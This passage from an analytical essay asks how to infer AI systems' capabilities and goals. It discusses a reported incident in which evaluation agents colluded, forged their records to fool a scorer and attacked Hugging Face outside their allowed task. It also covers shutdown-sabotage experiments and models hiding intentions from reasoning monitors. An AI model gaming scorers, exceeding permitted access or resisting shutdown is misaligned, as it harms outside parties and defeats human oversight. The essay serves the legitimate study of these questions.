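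The estimates also become imprecise when a system can do nearly every task in the test. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the test had too few tasks that the model could not do.

### A game about who knows what

Testers can sometimes distinguish knowledge from familiarity by altering a well-known task. Some models, for example, failed false-belief puzzles after small changes. In one puzzle, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent in 2023, GPT-3.5 answered as if she would still expect chocolate.

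This looks like memorised answers, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes another possibility, that the models could keep track of beliefs but knew too little about objects such as transparent bags. Later researchers found that models avoided many of these errors when the puzzle spelled out what the change implied, for example that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag.

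Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, invented a game instead of using the familiar puzzles. The player reads about a room where people come and go while others move objects between containers. At the end, somebody has to name what one of the containers holds. The player can tell a character something, ask one for information, or pass.

A correct answer from the player's team earns one point, and telling or asking loses half a point. If a teammate left before someone swapped the ball in the box for a banana, the player should tell him, because the team then gains half a point overall instead of nothing. If the teammate already knows what is in the box, the player should pass, because telling him would lose half a point for no benefit. Some rounds test whether the player helps an opponent by mistake, or notices that she was out of the room and needs to ask.

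Ackerman gave 28 models 26 scenarios, ten times each, with different objects and containers. Ten people played each scenario once. These players came from online groups interested in AI safety, so they were probably not typical, but their high scores show that the game was clear enough to play. A player who always chose the same one of the two plausible actions would have been right half the time.

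When models had to act without writing out any reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The most recent ones matched the human players at tracking what other characters knew, but did little better than chance at recognising their own ignorance. When they could reason in writing first, the best models were almost perfect at everything tested. A tester who hadn't let them do so would have underestimated them.

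Ackerman then complicated some stories with events that did not affect anyone's beliefs, and others with changes of belief, as when someone moves an object while the teammate is away and then moves it back. For the models that had done well without written reasoning, extra events had little consistent effect, but extra changes of belief led to more mistakes.

This is what we would expect if the models were keeping track of beliefs. If they were only matching the stories to familiar text, it is less clear why they would handle irrelevant events so much better. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model could also do well by tracking who was in the room at each move, without any general idea of belief. But a model that uses this method on new stories is doing more than repeating answers it has seen.

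### Measurements from late 2026

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next survey of publicly available models' abilities, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR had added much longer tasks and some with no automatic check. In one of these, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

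Tasks like these have no hidden answer for the model to find, but the result depends on who judges it. Models also appear less capable on these tasks than on coding tasks, where developers can train them on problems that a computer marks automatically.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the same contrast appears when companies use AI for their own work. He cites internal OpenAI figures for the length of real research tasks that the company's models complete 80 per cent of the time. This length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted.

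Naam takes this to show that the benchmarks overstate what models can do. The figures may also reflect poor instructions, since colleagues are often vague and leave out what everyone in the office knows. A model might do better if somebody explained the job properly. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by distinguishing a model's general capacity from its capacity in the setting where people will use it. An employer who can't provide better instructions has good reason to care more about how the model does in her own office, even if it could do much more elsewhere.

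## Judging what an AI system aims at from what it does

An employer also needs to know what a system will do if its job turns out to be impossible. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. This was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, because the specified weakness did not let anyone in.

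Many of the agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness, and agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. Since nobody had asked for the attack, observers had to work out its purpose from what the agents did and wrote.

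### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer (the program that marks the tasks) worked, and were less interested in stealing answers. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Over six days at OpenAI, they examined the records of about 1,300 agents, including each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. Here, "wanted" and "believed" need only have the undemanding sense that Grzankowski and colleagues defend for language models.

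The best evidence for this conclusion is that within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they did not simply submit the flags. They held back because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags.

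An observer who assumed that the agents' beliefs were true, as Davidson's principle of charity recommends, would therefore have misread their motive. Agents that knew how the scorer worked would have had no reason to break into another company to learn about it, so the observer would have looked for some other explanation. We can recognize that they were trying to learn about the scorer only if we know about their false belief, which the investigators learned of from what the agents wrote.

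The investigators also had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour of recruitment. It found that 97 had expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It also found that 66 showed a broader interest in gaining shared equipment or passwords, and 44 were exploring opportunistically.

The counts of 97 and 89 do little to separate the two leading explanations, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have expressed both interests. The system therefore also picked a main motive for each agent, which was understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. But an agent could want records of earlier attempts because they might show how the scorer had marked them, so some of the 30 per cent may also have mainly wanted to understand the scorer.

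What an agent did when part of the plan failed is better evidence of its aim. One of the main organisers hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the practice programs, so that the agents could replace an impossible program with an easier one. When other agents looked and found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. Anscombe's man at the pump would likewise lose his reason to pump if he learned that nobody lived in the house any more. If the organiser had wanted access to the computers for its own sake, the lack of a connection would have given it no reason to stop.

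The agents' willingness to help one another is harder to explain. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would be useful to the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this, although many of those that volunteered thought they had already spoiled their chances. One agent, which justified joining the attack with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," may have been copying its peers as much as pursuing a goal.

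A researcher also pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on a message board. The investigators did not rule out this explanation, because the effects of training were outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

The investigators looked for signs that the agents were hiding from people. At least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their own records, but in every case the investigators saw, the stated purpose was to fool the automatic scorer. Reasoning about how to avoid human detection was rare and weak. This makes a secret plan against OpenAI's staff less likely, though the investigators say their searches could have missed a few much clearer examples.

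### What the investigators could not settle

The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Sol made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They also could not rule out that it had lied to them. They checked some of its work by hand, but did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully.

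The records were also incomplete. The investigators estimate that they had records of a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board, and about 7 per cent of these contained false entries that agents had made while testing ways to alter the records. The false entries they found were small and obvious, but a skilful forgery would have been harder to notice.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that, while drafting, they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They stand by their conclusions, but an outside reader cannot check many of them.

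Above all, the investigators could not rerun the incident, because about 95 per cent of the attacking agents came from a research model that the investigators could not use. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. With the model, the investigators could have told a new group of agents that the scorer checked only the flag. If the new agents had handed in their flags and stopped, this would have been strong evidence that the first group had attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer. If the new agents had attacked anyway, the investigators would have had to look for another motive.

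### Models that resisted being shut down

Researchers could run this kind of experiment in the dispute about models that resisted shutdown. In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, gave models a series of maths problems to fetch and solve one at a time. Partway through, the models received a message that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when Palisade had told it beforehand to allow a shutdown.

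The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’* describes the models as learning to fight for their survival. Palisade's own researchers have said they never claimed this, and that they thought the models were mostly trying to finish the task. A survival drive and a wish to finish the maths problems would produce the same sabotage, so we cannot tell from the sabotage alone which explanation is right.

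In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda varied the instructions in experiments on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the model a similar set of maths problems and counted it as complying only if it asked for the next problem straight after the shutdown message. They ran each version 1,000 times.

| Instructions | When the shutdown came | Complied at once |
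|---|---|---|
| No advance warning | During the task | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | During the task | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown comes before all other instructions | During the task | 100% |
| As above, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | During the task | 100% |
| Original instructions, without the clarification | After the task | 100% |

Gemini's 7 per cent compliance rate excludes runs in which it tried to save its results or hand in its answers early. It therefore did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93 per cent. Most people would try to save their work if they learned that their computer was about to switch off.

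According to Rajamanoharan and Nanda, the model resisted because its instructions left unclear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. Whenever it failed to comply after a warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish its task or at least avoid losing its work. The resistance disappeared when the instructions made the priority clear. The same clarification worked for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each.

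The last row of the table is the best evidence against a survival drive. If the model had wanted to keep running for its own sake, it would have had as much reason to resist after handing in its answers as before, but it never resisted after handing them in. The fourth row also counts against a strong drive, since the threat of replacement made no difference. But the model could still have a weak preference for survival that gives way to a clear order.

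The model may also not have taken the shutdown seriously. Rajamanoharan and Nanda used a second copy of Gemini to classify its reasoning, and had people check a sample. Among the runs where the model failed to comply, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33 per cent of those without a warning and 89 per cent of those with one. Some apparent resistance may therefore be an attempt to solve what the model took to be a trick question.

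These experiments make a strong survival drive much less likely, but they do not remove the worry that prompted them. Nearly any task is harder to finish once the machine is off, so a system that cares only about its task has a reason to prevent a shutdown, even if it does not value its own existence. Rajamanoharan and Nanda can answer that a clear instruction fixes this, but would not fix a drive that overrode instructions.

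The fix may not always work. A run of 1,000 successes is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Palisade also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's wording, it worked less well than their own. A developer might therefore write an instruction that seems clear to her and still find that the model resists.

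### The lesson of the signing chimpanzees

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on whether AI systems have hidden aims repeats mistakes made in the 1960s and 1970s, when several psychologists tried to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee raised by Allen and Beatrix Gardner, learned 132 signs within a few years. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Many people took this for a new compound word, but she may have been naming the water and the bird separately.

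Herbert Terrace of Columbia University began as an enthusiast and named his chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. He then recorded every exchange between Nim and his trainers, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, mostly repeated requests for an orange. He may have learned only that the orange would come sooner if he kept signing. After Terrace published his results, the field lost its funding.

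Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that researchers who studied language in apes relied on anecdotes, wanted a particular answer and lacked adequate control conditions. They say these researchers also never made clear what would count as language, or what a more mundane explanation would predict. They see the same faults in studies of AI "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people do not want. They think the risk could be real and should be studied more carefully for that reason.

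They also separate a system's propensity to do something from its capability to do it, much as al-Ghazali separated will from power. If a model deceives people when a researcher tells it to, this shows that it can deceive, but not that it would do so otherwise. In one experiment they discuss, the model is told to achieve its goal at all costs and then comes across information that its developers want something else. If it disables a safeguard, it may only be following the instruction. Like Nim's trainers, the researchers may have prompted the behavior they observed. Readers are still likely to see a motive, because of the tendency Hume described.

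Researchers who study scheming have a great advantage over Terrace. He could not put Nim back in the same room on the same morning and change one word, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda did something close to this thousands of times. This advantage supports Summerfield and colleagues' demand for controls, since running them made the dispute about shutdown much clearer.

They could also reply that a dangerous act matters even if nobody knows the motive. Being wrong about Washoe's grammar would have done no great harm, but Hugging Face needed to stop the agents whether they were curious, obedient or malicious. One well-documented case is enough to show that agents can do such a thing without being asked. That is a good reason to publish alarming cases early, but not to describe them as evidence of a particular goal, because the remedy depends on the goal. Clearer instructions may help a system that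 misread its task, but they would do much less for one that understood the instructions and ignored them.

The attack on Hugging Face avoids some of the faults that Summerfield and colleagues describe, since nobody had designed it to produce misbehaviour and it involved hundreds of agents. But the agents came mostly from one model, faced similar tasks and read each other's messages, so it would be better to treat them as one group than as 700 independent cases.

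### Role play and the question of whose will it is

These arguments assume a single thing whose goal we are trying to find. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds questioned this in *Role play with large language models* (2023), where they suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. The model has learned from human writing how all sorts of people talk, and it continues a conversation in a way that suits the character it has been given.

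They use the game of twenty questions to show how this differs from ordinary human conduct. A person thinks of an object before answering questions about it, but a chatbot may not have chosen one. If the player asks it to reveal the object, then returns to the same point in the conversation and asks again, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Similarly, a model that says it wants to survive may be continuing a familiar kind of story about machines, and might have said the opposite if the conversation had begun differently.

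Role play can still do harm. Shanahan and his co-authors point out that someone who sends real money to a swindling chatbot gets no comfort from learning that it was only playing a swindler. The agents at Hugging Face had access to real computers, unlike an actor who pretends to poison the king with an empty cup, so their break-in was real whatever character they were playing.

It is harder to tell whose will the break-in shows. If a model is like al-Ghazali's pen, which has no will of its own, we should look for the goal in whoever wrote the instructions. This works fairly well for an experiment that orders a model to pursue its goal at all costs, but not for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's instructions ruled out what the agents did.

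We could say instead that the will belongs to the character. Two agents running on the same model can then have different goals, just as one actor can play a thief and later a judge. Some evidence supports this. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided to avoid it. Another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data because it would manipulate someone outside the test. But most agents that read the board during the attack joined in, so the model must have had some tendency to produce characters that would.

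It seems best to ask how well a goal persists when the model's character or instructions change. Gemini's resistance disappeared when the instructions made the priority clear, so in that experiment the goal came from the task. If a model pursued the same goal whether it was acting as a tutor, a programmer or a travel agent, and continued after clear orders to stop, it would be more natural to attribute the goal to the model. Nobody has shown this for the agents at Hugging Face, since they all had the same kind of task.

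### Written reasoning as testimony

In both cases, the investigators relied heavily on what the models had written while reasoning. This resembles asking Anscombe's man at the pump why he is pumping. It may even be better evidence, because a model writes its reasoning before it acts and reads it back as it continues, whereas a person often explains an action only afterwards, when the explanation can no longer have affected it.

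But a model can act on something its reasoning leaves out. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as another person's answer. The models often switched to the suggested answer, but their reasoning mentioned relying on the hint in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases.

Suppose a hint changed half of a model's answers, and the model's reasoning mentions the hint in a quarter of those cases and never otherwise. If the reasoning mentions the hint, we can be confident that the hint changed the answer. If it does not, the chance that the hint changed the answer falls only from 50 to 43 per cent. So an agent's written statement that it is trying to fool the scorer is much better evidence about its aims than the absence of such a statement.

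When a model doesn't mention a hint that influenced its answer, it may be unaware of the influence. This explanation is simpler than the one some researchers have given, that the model is trying to deceive. People are also influenced by things they fail to mention. A shopper may buy a jar because it is at eye level and sincerely say that she prefers the brand. To show deception, we would need evidence that the model had some grasp of the hint's influence and left it out in order to mislead.

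Models' written reasoning can also become less honest under pressure. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which developers monitored models' reasoning to prevent cheating, and the models seem to have learned to leave their real intentions out of it. Punishing models for revealing that they intend to cheat may therefore stop them from revealing it, whether or not they stop cheating.

The agents at Hugging Face went to great lengths to disguise their actions from the scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that they tried to disguise their reasoning, although a scorer with full access to their records could have read it. An agent that writes openly about forging evidence is probably not writing to impress a reader, which is a reason to give some weight to what these agents wrote. Their notes can still be hard to understand. Many are clipped and full of private terms, and when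 the investigators had to paraphrase a passage, they sometimes marked a part whose meaning they were unsure of.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that chains of thought had become harder to monitor, so future investigators may have less evidence. If the agents' reasoning had been unreadable, the investigators would still have known that hundreds of agents had attacked Hugging Face, but they might not have discovered that a false belief about the scorer explained the attack.

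### Looking inside the model

Al-Ghazali's observer could watch the writer's hand and ask her questions, but he could not observe her knowledge of French directly. Researchers can record every number inside a language model as it runs, and they can change some of those numbers and run the model again.

These numbers come without labels. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a way of labelling them. The lens measures how an internal pattern affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that this identifies the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize".

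Suppose that strengthening a certain pattern by 0.01 raises the model's score for the word "France" by 0.03 in one conversation and by 0.01 in another. The rates are 3 and 1, so the average is 2. If the pattern raises the score for "France" more than for any other word across a large number of conversations, a researcher can reasonably label it "France". (A Jacobian is a table of such rates, with one entry for each internal number and each output.)

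Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns they find in this way the J-space. According to Anthropic, the company where they work, once "France" is active there, its model Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. This is better evidence of general knowledge about France than a single correct answer about Paris would be, because the same pattern serves several purposes. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its more advanced reasoning abilities, so the patterns contribute to Claude's reasoning and do not merely accompany its answers.

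Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available for conscious thought and report. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) examine this comparison in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, written after several exchanges with one of the J-space paper's authors. Whether Claude is conscious is part of the thick problem, and an investigator who only wants to know what a system is trying to do can leave it open.

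The researcher still has to interpret the patterns the lens finds, because their labels come from their effects on the model's output. A pattern is labeled "France" because it makes the model more likely to produce text about France. The researcher is now examining the model's internals, but she is still inferring a hidden cause from its effects, much as al-Ghazali did.

A label can also be usually right but wrong in a particular case. A pattern that usually leads a model to write "bank" might concern money in most conversations but a river in another. And we cannot tell from a single word what attitude the model has to the thing it names. If we had found "scorer" active in one of the agents at Hugging Face, the agent might have been planning to fool the scorer, worrying that the scorer would catch it, or reading another agent's message about the scorer. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem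 applies here too, since somebody has to decide which internal states count as beliefs and which as goals.

Experiments on a model's internals can narrow down what it aims at. In a safe copy of the test, researchers could weaken the pattern for "scorer" and see whether the agent stopped trying to disguise its work. They could then give the agent a task marked in a different way. If the same internal state led it to look for weaknesses in the new marking by different means, they would have some reason to think the state represented a goal of passing by whatever method worked. They would not have that reason if the state only made the agent mention scorers more often.

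Failing to find a goal in the J-space would show much less than finding one. Anthropic says the J-space plays no part in most of what the model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts. A habit such as helping whoever asks could affect an agent's choices without appearing there as a word the model was about to say.
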